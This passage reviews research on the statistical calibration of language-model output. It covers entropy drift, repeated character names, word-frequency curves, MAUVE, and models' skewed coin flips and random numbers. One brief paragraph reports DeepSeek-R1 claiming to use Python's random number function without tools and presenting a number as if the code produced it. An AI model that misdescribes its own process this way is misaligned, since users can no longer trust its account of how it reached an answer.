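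The two methods agree here only because B's continuations are equally likely. Cao and colleagues show that, in general, the future-entropy adjustment is an approximation to rescaling that is accurate for small changes. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that whole-passage rescaling equals low-temperature sampling with a correction for each token's likely continuations, so matching it exactly requires information about text the model hasn't written yet. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that this correction favours tokens with more predictable continuations.

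Braverman and colleagues tried a version with only one word of lookahead. On the Penn Treebank LSTM, it lowered the perplexity of long generated passages by almost 20 points, closing more than half of the gap between 93.1 and 58.3.

Cao and colleagues extended the idea to the whole remaining passage. Their procedure starts at the last token and works backwards:

1. It chooses how strongly to adjust the current position, using whichever strength gives the lowest log loss on human text.
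2. It samples many continuations from the adjusted model and measures their entropy.
3. It trains a separate predictor to estimate that entropy from the earlier text, then moves back one position.

Because the procedure works backwards, the later adjustments are already fixed when a predictor has to estimate their effect. The main theorem limits the final gap between entropy and log loss to 2δ per token, plus a small term for imperfect fitting, if every predictor has an average error of at most δ. The log loss is no higher than the original model's. A model can therefore be stable without being narrow, at least in principle.

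The proof assumes that the predictors work well on new human text, which Cao and colleagues consider plausible but didn't test. They also describe the procedure as impractical. It needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token, which comes to about 50 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000. Each predictor requires its own set of sampled continuations.

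*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) introduces a practical version called EPIC, which looks four tokens ahead. To save time, EPIC first rules out candidates that couldn't be chosen whatever their future entropy, which usually leaves only a handful to examine. In the paper's tests, EPIC's entropy stayed closer to the target than that of top-k, top-p or min-p sampling.

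In comparisons judged by a language model, EPIC's stories beat those from min-p sampling 58% of the time, and its summaries did so 56% of the time. EPIC's stories also shared fewer phrases with one another than those from the truncation methods. On school mathematics problems, EPIC got 85% right, compared with 79% for always choosing the most probable token. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that the test had about 82 problems and that EPIC solved only about five more.

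EPIC's guarantee is also narrower than that of the full procedure. It covers uncertainty over the next four tokens after human text, while the drift builds up over hundreds of tokens of the model's own writing. When human text isn't available, Ahmed and Singh allow the target to come from a larger model's output, but EPIC would then copy any miscalibration in that model.

### Newer models and longer passages

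Cao and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Current models often write far more than that in one response. The fitted trends suggest that larger base models would still drift on prose, but the difference between the older and newer model families shows that training methods can alter the trend. Outsiders can't easily check the leading commercial models, because measuring log loss requires a model's probabilities for text it didn't write, and developers rarely release the base versions.

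Models that reason at length before answering could behave differently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how accurately models carry out a long series of steps when the record of earlier steps contains mistakes. Models without such reasoning made more mistakes when the record contained more, and larger models were no more resistant. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate at the hundredth step however many errors the record contained. This suggests that some models can recover from their own errors, although the study measured accuracy, not entropy.

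Testing entropy calibration on the reasoning itself would also require similar human text on which to measure the log loss. Little of it exists, because people seldom write down thousands of words of trial and error before answering a question.

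## Character names and word frequencies in generated text

People who can't see a model's probabilities can still count how often something appears in its output. Character names are convenient to count because they are easy to extract, most stories would work with many different names, and there are records of how common each name is among real people.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt gave the model five items to include in the story, either as pictures or as a list of words. For English stories whose prompts gave no instructions about names, the table compares the most common character names with the most common names in a US register of baby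 names for 2008.

| Rank | Generated characters | Share | US babies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elara | 18.0% | Jacob | 0.7% |
| 2 | Tiber | 12.3% | Michael | 0.6% |
| 3 | Leo | 7.5% | Ethan | 0.6% |
| 4 | Elias | 4.8% | Emma | 0.6% |
| 5 | Maya | 4.5% | Isabella | 0.6% |

The five generated names account for 47% of the characters but at most 3% of the babies, since none of them is among the register's five most common names. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.44.

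The study's main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i appears cᵢ times among N characters, this chance is Σcᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]. It averaged 7.3%, about the same as if each model chose evenly among 14 names. For the US babies, the chance can't exceed 0.7%, the share of the most common name.

High concentration alone doesn't always distinguish models from people. María makes up 12.3% of the Spanish register, while Leo, the top name in the Spanish stories, makes up 9.2% of characters. The stories differ from the register in which names are common, since Leo isn't among the register's 100 most popular.

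### Comparison with human fiction

A birth register is an imperfect benchmark for fiction, since novelists don't choose names the way parents do. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) compared generated stories with published novels instead. Four small current models were each given five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. Elias appeared in 26.5% of the 20,000 stories and a lighthouse in 51.2%. The name was about 900 times as common per million words as in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. It was also rare in amateur fiction, appearing in only 50 of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum.

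The bare request probably explains some of this gap, because the Reddit authors were responding to many different prompts. But names were also heavily concentrated in the stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, which had to include five items.

Models favour different names, so pooled figures can understate how repetitive one model is. In Hamilton and Mimno's sample, most mentions of Elias came from Gemini, most mentions of Mara from GPT and most mentions of Elara from OLMo. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" for 56% of its stories.

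The names are rare in training text too. OLMo's developers publish its training data, and only 3.8% of the stories used in its post-training contain any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found most typical of generated stories. A model that copied those frequencies would not use the words so often in its own stories, which suggests that post-training amplified a small part of its data.

### What happens after a ban

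Mozo Quesada and colleagues also gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The models repeated other names instead. In about 200 stories per model, Gemma 3 27B named 68 characters Tiber without the instruction and 44 Hemlock with it, while Ministral 3 14B named 30 characters Elias without it and 42 Veyra with it. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

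The paper states that the new names are just as concentrated, but its averages show a substantial improvement, with the chance of two characters sharing a name falling from 7.3% to about 1.6%. The names also became less natural. In English, the share of characters whose name appears in the US register fell from 52% to 20%. The ban backfired on Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters. When told which names to avoid, it began naming them and called 78 of them Zorvath. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

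A method that counts names across stories worked better. The model writes a story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names. A program rejects any set containing a name that accounts for 2% or more of characters, either in the model's usual output or in the current batch. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept the share of real English names at 44%, but used about 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from asking for several sets, which reduced the chance to 0.8% without counting names.

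Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that the method reuses names less often than human fiction does, so it overshoots if the goal is to match human frequencies. A calibrated generator would repeat common names as often as human writers do. It wouldn't need a record of its earlier stories, because independent draws from the right distribution already give the right frequencies.

### Good stories in an odd collection

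A reader who scores stories one at a time can't detect that a model overuses a name. An editor could read a good story about a botanist called Elara and see no problem, since a human author could have chosen that name. If 18 of the next 100 characters are also called Elara, the editor will notice the repetition, even though no individual story is worse for it.

Ratings of stories also show that quality and diversity can vary separately. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people read sets of five stories and scored each set from 1 to 5. Two training methods tied on quality at about 4.0, but one scored 2.8 for diversity and the other 3.9. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three readers compare pairs of stories and found no clear preference between names from the counting method and the usual ones. The readers preferred the counting method's names in six of 12 comparisons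 and the usual names in two, and tied on four. Twelve comparisons may be too few to detect a real preference, but readers who see only two stories also have little chance to notice a name that recurs across hundreds.

The problem extends to plots. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum and collected stories by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. An automated method decided which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third, and it agreed with human judges 82% of the time. When the third story was by a person and one of the two was by another person, the method chose the human one only 30.8% of the time. When the third story was by a model and one of the two was by the same model, the method chose the same model's story between 80% and 90% of the time for most models.

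A human story was therefore usually closer to a model's story than to another human's. This can happen if models write near the average of human stories. In any set of points, the average squared distance between two random points is twice that from a random point to the centre. A generator that always wrote the central story would look more typical than a human author in any single comparison, even though its stories would all be the same. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that changing the temperature, or telling models what to avoid, did little to increase variety.

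### Word-rank curves and vocabulary growth

The same counting works for every word in a collection. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) defines Zipf's law as a power law between a word's frequency and its rank, with an exponent usually close to 1 in human text. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line with a slope of about −1. Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct words grows as a text gets longer. Models can easily match both laws approximately. An LSTM trained on newspaper text already reproduced both, according to *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017).

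The exact word-frequency curves of human and generated text still differ. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million words of human text with eight million from various models. The human text contained 122,758 distinct words and the generated text 46,260. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the generated text. The slope of the word-frequency curve was −1.59 for human text and −1.97 for generated text, but leaving out words that appeared only once roughly halved this difference. The human sample may also have covered more topics.

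Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, reduced topic differences between human and generated text by having Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human documents without changing their meaning. They added a ninth collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Among words ranked below the top 2,000, the curve of word frequency against rank was steeper for the models in all nine collections, which means that they used fewer rare words. Among the 2,000 most common words, the curve was flatter for the models in eight of the nine, which means that they spread their use of common words more evenly than people did.

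### A million poems

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1,130,888 poems with 16 open-weight models. The prompts covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, and other models wrote many of the prompts to vary the wording. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other patterns were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

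| Share of all uses covered by the most common 1% | Models | Published human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | 46–62% | 25% |
| Rhyming pairs | 31–50% | 12% |

The human figures come from only 1,442 poems, compared with about 70,000 per model. Larger collections contain more distinct words, which can raise the share of uses covered by the most common 1%. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, that share is 53% for a 10,000-word vocabulary and 62% for a 100,000-word one. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from collection size. The human poems also had a different mix of forms and subjects.

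The models had a wide vocabulary. Even the one with the fewest rhymes used 3,794 different words in rhymes within two lines of each other. Small samples show little of this range because rare words and rhymes seldom appear in them.

### Comparing whole texts with MAUVE

Word-rank curves ignore which words hold which ranks. If every Mary in a collection of human novels became Elara, and every Elara became Mary, the curve would not change. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed a score that compares the texts themselves:

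1. Collect a few thousand human texts and a few thousand generated ones.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places similar texts close together.
3. Sort all the embeddings into clusters, 500 by default, and record the share of human texts (P) and generated texts (Q) in each.
4. Compare both sets of shares with mixtures of the two, and combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the shares are identical.

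MAUVE uses mixtures because the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one distribution to another can be infinite when a cluster contains only human text or only model text. If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's, each mixture is R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. The divergence from Q to R is large when the model writes texts that people don't, and the divergence from P to R is large when people write texts that the model doesn't. Each divergence D becomes a coordinate e^(−5D). Varying λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it.

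Suppose human stories split evenly between two clusters, while 90% of a model's stories fall in the first. An equal mixture of the two distributions puts 70% of stories in the first cluster and 30% in the second. The divergence from this mixture is 0.116 for the model and 0.087 for the human stories, which gives the point (0.56, 0.65). If the model's shares matched the human ones, the point would be (1, 1).

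For GPT-2, always choosing the most probable token scored 0.02, ordinary sampling 0.88 and top-p sampling 0.94. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements of how human the text seemed. But GPT-2's samples often had faults that a reader could see in a single passage, so this correlation is weaker evidence about models whose individual stories are good.

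The score also depends on what the embedding captures. If stories about Elara and stories about Mary land in the same clusters, MAUVE can't detect the wrong names. *emb-diversity* (2026) shows how much the choice of embedding can affect a different score, which estimates the effective number of distinct texts in a collection. It compared about 800 human and 800 generated essays on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the scores were similar, at 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the generated ones. With an embedding of style, they were 3.3 and 1.57.

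### Entropy of essays and human text

In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) reduced the comparison to one number. He asked 18 models for essays on about 1,000 subjects, including countries, mammals and varieties of apple, and compared the essays with the Open American National Corpus, a public collection of American English.

| Text | Estimated entropy, labelled bits per word |
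|---|---|
| Models, temperatures 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.574 |
| Models, temperatures 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.618 |
| Corpus, written | 0.716 |
| Corpus, spoken | 1.255 |

The reported figure of 0.716 bits per word is probably per character. The method predicts each character from up to six characters of context, and 0.716 bits is far too low for a whole word. At roughly six characters per word, 0.716 bits per character would be 4.3 bits per word, close to GPT-2's log loss of 4.6 bits on web text.

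The estimates are also unreliable because there are too many possible contexts to count. An alphabet of 45 characters allows about eight billion six-character sequences. When a sequence appears only once in the sample, the next character looks certain and contributes no entropy. This error should be larger for small or varied collections, so it would tend to lower the human figures more than the models'. But the final figures also depend on extending a fitted curve to infinitely long contexts, which can fail badly. For Mistral's models at temperature 1.5, this extrapolation gave a negative entropy, which is impossible, even though the sample was almost as large as the written corpus.

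The choice of texts biases the comparison towards finding low entropy in models. Essays by 18 models on the same subjects will repeat many phrases, whereas the American corpus mixes genres. Its spoken part is an especially poor comparison, because conversation contains hesitations and unfinished sentences that essays rarely do. The written part is a fairer comparison, and the gap between it and the models is much smaller.

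These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding by Cao and colleagues that entropy rises too high in long passages, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Cao and colleagues | Scharringhausen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly base models | Assistants |
| Temperature | 1 in the main tests | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Text | Continuations of articles, stories and code | Essays on set subjects |
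| Estimate | The model's own uncertainty at each token | Character patterns in the pooled essays |
| Compared with | The model's log loss on human text | The same estimate for human text |

Lower temperatures and instruction tuning usually reduce entropy, so an assistant can write predictable essays even though the base model it was built from can become incoherent.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*. People and six models, four of them assistants, continued the same passages, and the researchers compared continuations of 466 to 489 words. Word-frequency entropy was similar for both groups, but a standard compression program, which saves space by replacing repeated strings, shrank the models' text more. The extra regularity therefore came mainly from repeated sequences rather than a narrower choice of words within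 each text. After about 20 sentences, the models' text became steadily more compressible, while the human text did not.

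## Coin flips, dice and random numbers

A request for random numbers has an exact target. A fair coin should land heads half the time, and a fair die should show each face one time in six. Tests of random numbers can therefore compare a model's frequencies with an undisputed target, which doesn't exist for choices such as a character's name.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. The simplest were a coin with a 70% chance of heads, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bell curve. The hardest had long tails or several parameters. For each distribution, each model produced 1,000 numbers in a single reply and another 1,000 in separate requests, one number per request.

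For distributions with distinct outcomes, such as coin flips, the researchers used the chi-square test. It takes the difference between the observed and expected count for each outcome, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. A thousand flips of a supposedly fair coin pass with 540 heads (a sum of 6.4) but fail with 541 (6.7). For continuous numbers they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, at any value, between the share of generated numbers below that value and the share of properly random numbers below it. With the cut-offs they chose, a perfect generator would fail about 1% of the time.

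### One reply or a thousand requests

When the models wrote all the numbers in one reply, the median model passed one of the 15 tests, and GPT-4o, the best, passed six. When each number was requested separately, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama-4-Scout passed only the 70% coin test.

With 1,000 numbers, even a small error can make a model fail, but most of these errors were large. Zhao and colleagues measured roughly how far, on average, each number would have to move for a model's output to match the target distribution. For numbers between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give a distance of 0.25. When each number was requested separately, eight of the 11 models scored between 0.15 and 0.20, and the other three did worse. On the 70% coin, most models were off by about 0.3, the same error as always giving the more likely result.

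Separate requests and a single long reply give different results because the model's input differs. Every separate request starts from the same text, so the model assigns the same probabilities each time. If it gives heads a 95% probability, about 95% of the answers will be heads. In a single reply, each result becomes part of the input for the next. After a long stretch of heads, the model can raise the probability of tails and bring the total back towards the target.

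Gu, De and colleagues tested this explanation more directly (*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, 2026). When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for digits from 0 to 9 in separate requests and listed all its earlier answers in each new prompt, the frequencies became reasonably even. When the prompt contained only the latest answer, they stayed badly skewed. The first number of a long reply also had the wrong frequencies across repeated runs, as one would expect when the model has no earlier numbers to balance.

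This balancing creates new patterns. With the full list in the prompt, the model tended to move away from its recent answers. Some long replies repeated the same values every ten numbers, so the totals were perfectly even but the sequence wasn't random. Zhao and colleagues' tests ignore order and can't detect this kind of pattern, so even their low pass rate for single replies may overstate the models' performance. They also found that the output of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, moved closer to the target early in a long reply but further away after about 1,000 numbers.

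In 2023, by contrast, Renda and colleagues found that separate draws were more accurate than successive ones for LLaMA models, mostly base models, with up to ten sample numbers in the prompt. Smaller models often began repeating themselves when writing a long list. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers read the separate-draw frequencies directly from the models' probabilities at temperature 1 but generated the lists at temperature 0.8 with truncation and a penalty for repeated tokens.

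Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities but doesn't solve the problem. When Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10 on Qwen3 models, the numbers still failed the tests, and many replies no longer followed the requested format. Long reasoning before the answer didn't help either.

### How many flips reveal a biased coin

Suppose a model's coin lands heads 60% of the time. One simple test to distinguish it from a fair coin is to flip it n times and call it biased if more than 55% of the flips are heads. The share of heads varies between sets of flips with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, which shrinks as n grows. With 100 flips, this is five percentage points, so the 55% threshold is only one standard deviation from either coin's true rate, and the test is wrong about 16% of the time.

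| Chance of a wrong verdict | Flips needed, fair coin or 60% coin | Flips needed, fair coin or 55% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 100 | 400 |
| 5% | about 270 | about 1,080 |
| 1% | about 540 | about 2,160 |

Halving a coin's bias quadruples the number of flips needed to detect it. A user who asks for 10 or 20 flips has little chance of noticing that the coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but a test with 1,000 flips will almost always detect it.

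A generator can produce the right proportion of heads and still be predictable. If it alternates heads and tails for 100 flips, exactly half are heads, but anyone who has seen one flip can predict all the others. If it switches sides only 70% of the time, someone who always bets on a switch will still win 70% of the bets.

Alternation also keeps totals closer to an even split than chance would. The total from 1,000 fair flips has a standard deviation of about 16 heads. For a generator that switches 70% of the time, it is only about 10, because each result partly cancels the one before. This generator is less likely than a real coin to fail a chi-square test on its total. A sound test must also check the order, for instance by counting switches.

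### Coin flips by models and people

People are also bad at generating random numbers, and psychologists have studied their mistakes for about a century. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) used that research to compare six models with fair coins and people. They asked each model for one flip, or for 20 flips in one reply. The table shows results at temperature 1 for prompts that specified a fair coin.

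| Source | Heads on a single flip | Heads on the first of 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 81% | 94% |
| People | – | about 80% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |

People start with heads partly because English speakers say "heads or tails" in that order. In earlier research, 87% of people started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% did when the instructions mentioned tails first. The models did not consistently show this effect. Qwen showed the opposite, starting with heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% when it mentioned tails first.

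After the first flip, the models switched sides too often. A sequence of eight flips has seven chances to switch, and a fair coin switches on half of them, or 3.5 times on average. People switch about 60% of the time, and most of the models averaged about five switches, or 71%, even at high temperatures. The models also produced too few long runs. In 20 fair flips, there is a 77% chance of a run of at least four identical results, but all the models rarely produced even three heads in a row.

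These habits make the next flip easier to guess. Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of heads on the eighth flip from the previous seven, then measured its average squared error. No method can do better than 0.25 for a fair coin. If a sequence switches with probability a and has no other pattern, the best possible error is a(1 − a), so the human switching rate of 60% implies 0.24, almost exactly the best result reported for human sequences.

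Most of the models were more predictable than people. Llama 3 had an error of 0.149. If alternation were the only pattern, the model would have to switch about 82% of the time to produce an error that low. But part of its predictability came from how its sequences began, which was with heads, tails, heads, heads 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 had an error of 0.248, close to a fair coin's, so the problem varies even between versions of the same model.

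All six models date from 2023 or 2024. The results also exclude many replies, including most of GPT-3.5's at temperature 1, because the model refused to flip or gave no readable sequence.

### Why models alternate

One possible explanation is that models repeat sequences from their training text. If so, a model given the start of one of its earlier sequences should reproduce the rest. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave five models the first four or ten flips of such sequences. The new flips matched the old ones about half the time, as they would by chance, and no continuation matched in full.

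Training text also contains few coin-flip sequences for a model to recite. A search of about 2.1 million documents found fewer than 20 sequences of ten or more flips. Short strings of the letters H and T do occur, but mostly in computer code. In those strings, after an H, the next letter is also H between 62% and 81% of the time, so a model that copied them would repeat itself too often rather than alternate.

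The wording of the task doesn't explain the habit either. The researchers described the same fair choice in eight ways, including as bits in a string, steps in a random walk and assignments of patients to treatments. Every model they tested switched more than half the time under every description. This suggests that models have learned a general idea of what a random sequence looks like, similar to the mistaken human one. The result doesn't show where in the training data the idea comes from.

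Tokenization is harder to rule out. Some models have single tokens for pairs of flips, such as HT, which might encourage alternation. Blocking these tokens in Llama 3.1 barely changed its switching rate, from 62% to 64%, but this is weak evidence because the model produced none of them with that prompt format even without the block. Llama 3 provides better evidence against this explanation. When it wrote flips with spaces between them, it almost never used paired tokens but still switched 65% of the time.

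The output format made a large difference. When Llama 3 wrote the flips as one unbroken string, its switching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected of a fair coin. GPT-4's fell only from 68% to 60%. Tokenization may contribute, since neighbouring letters can merge into one token when no spaces separate them.

Training a model on coin flips doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce their frequencies. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of imaginary coins, with one flip per training example. For a coin with an 80% chance of heads, each prompt appeared with heads four times as often as with tails, so a model that matched its training data would output heads 80% of the time. All the models gave heads a probability above 90%. Memorising the examples can't explain this, because they contained the right ratio.

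### Language and range

When asked for a random number, models choose some numbers more often than others, and many of these are also popular with people. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, making 75,600 requests in total. The most common answers were 3 for numbers from 1 to 5 and 7 for numbers from 1 to 10. For numbers from 1 to 100, they included 37, 47 and 73. The models mostly avoided both ends of each range. In an informal online survey of 200,000 people, 7, 37, 73 and 77 were popular choices, and multiples of ten were the least popular.

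Models still favoured certain numbers when Gu and colleagues explicitly asked for a uniform distribution, and a model in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) chose 42 in 78% of such requests. These results are clearer evidence of poor calibration than Coronado-Blázquez's, whose prompt asked only for "a random number", because a typical human choice is arguably a reasonable answer to that. Gu and colleagues also found that base models come closer to uniform.

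A model's choices can depend on the language of the request and the order of the options. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from the numbers 1 to 10 in every English request, but in 57% of French requests and 34% of Japanese ones. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, the models were asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire" and favoured "up". When "up" and "down" were moved to the front of the list, the models favoured "left" and "right". They might prefer options in the middle of the list, since a preference for particular words can't explain the change.

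Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that the language of the request affected the results in seven newer models that accept both text and images. They asked each model for a coin flip 50 times in each language, without letting it reason first. Grok 4 Fast gave heads 34% of the time in English, 52% in Chinese, 64% in French and 72% in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but usually gave heads in French. In 50 fair flips, the share of heads falls between 36% and 64% about 97% of the time, so Grok's Chinese and French results could be chance, but Claude's could not.

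The number of options also affected how much the answers varied. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same one every time. Kimi K2.5 varied its answers in English but always gave the same number in Chinese. Other models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives. Four-digit security codes have 10,000 options, and most models scored above 0.87 on a scale where 0 means a single repeated answer and 1 means a uniform distribution. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.99. Claude scored below 0.27 because it kept giving the same code.

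The high scores for security codes are weaker evidence than they seem. The published formula divides the entropy of the answers by the entropy of a uniform choice among all the options. The entropy of 50 answers is highest when they all differ, and even then the formula gives only 0.42 with 10,000 options. The researchers must have scaled these scores differently, perhaps by the number of answers. On that scale, a generator that used only 1,000 of the 10,000 codes would repeat itself about once in 50 answers and score about 0.99. The scores show that most models seldom repeated a code, but an attacker who knew which codes a model produced most often might still need far fewer guesses than if the codes were random.

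### Exam answers and population quotas

The same failure appears when randomness is only part of a writing task. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, in separate requests, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. All six failed to do so. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, so a student who always chose C would get more than half the questions right. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

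The researchers also asked for descriptions of people in coats to use as prompts for an image generator. The instructions gave target shares for gender and ethnicity based on US census figures, a bell curve for height, and seven equally likely coat colours. The table shows some of the results for two models.

| Attribute | Target | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49.5% | 75.0% | 2.8% |
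| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 42.9% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Green coat | 14.3% | 54% | 55% |

The prompt may have caused some of these errors. Its one sample answer described a Hispanic woman, 165 cm tall, in a blue coat. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people and no blue coats, while Llama-4-Scout described far too many women and too many Hispanic people. GPT-4o may have avoided the sample and Llama-4-Scout may have copied it. But when the researchers tested five models on one attribute at a time, the models still failed 19 of the 20 tests.

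About 1.8% of people in the target population are taller than 190 cm, but a simulated population with GPT-4o's average and narrow spread of heights would contain almost nobody that tall. A designer who used it to test doorways or car seats would miss the people most likely to have trouble with them.

### When a random number generator helps

Skew does little harm when someone needs only one arbitrary choice, such as which of two restaurants to visit. Skew matters when many choices have to occur at the right frequencies, or when someone gains by guessing the next one.

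Gu and colleagues tested the second case with a security game. A model chooses one of four servers to inspect, and an attacker who has watched its past choices attacks the server it inspects least often. If the model inspects all four equally often, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, which is the lowest rate any inspection strategy can achieve. The prompt told the models to give each server an equal chance. The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

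Random assignment in medical trials is meant to stop doctors from steering particular patients towards a treatment. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked Llama 3.1 to assign 20 patients at random, it put consecutive patients in different groups 80% of the time, so a doctor who knew the previous assignment could usually guess the next one.

An ordinary random number generator removes the problem if a program can make the random choice outside the model. For exam questions, the program can shuffle the four answers after the model writes them. For population quotas, it can first draw the gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour, then have the model write a description that fits.

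Letting the model write and run its own code is less reliable. Most random number generators compute a fixed sequence from a starting value, called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python code, and the models correctly used its random number function. But every request started a fresh copy of the software, apparently with the same seed, so the results repeated. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time largely fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line of code. Requests sent at almost the same moment could still produce skewed results. A time-based seed is also a poor choice for security codes because an attacker may be able to guess it, so programmers use generators designed for cryptography.

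A model's output can also falsely describe using a random number generator. DeepSeek-R1 had no tools in Coronado-Blázquez's tests, but its written reasoning suggested using Python's random number function in more than 60% of cases. In many of those cases, it then gave a number as if the code had produced it.

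## How post-training narrows the distribution

Most of the models that failed the coin and number tests were assistants, so their errors could have come from pretraining, post-training or both. Comparing an assistant with its base model helps separate these causes. In most comparisons, the base model's frequencies are closer to the target, though often still wrong, and the assistant concentrates its output on fewer answers.

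### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four assistants built from each. Llama-Instruct is Meta's own assistant. The other three come from successive stages of Tulu, an openly documented training recipe. Tulu-SFT had supervised training on worked examples, Tulu-DPO added preference training, and Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning.

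The task was to pick a whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely, and each model repeated it until it had given 1,500 valid answers. Measured by chi-square, the base models' answers were further from uniform than real random draws, and the assistants' answers were at least roughly ten times further from uniform than the base models'. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have magnified an existing preference. Raising the temperature of the smaller assistants until their entropy at least matched the base model's didn't make their answers as uniform as the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to invalid outputs.

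When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the total counts of each number became more even, and three of the four larger assistants came closer to uniform than their base model. But the assistants avoided repeating numbers. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only 0.15% of such sequences contain none. Every assistant most often produced no repeats, whereas both base models most often produced three, as fair draws do.

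West and Potts also had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a program read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
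|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
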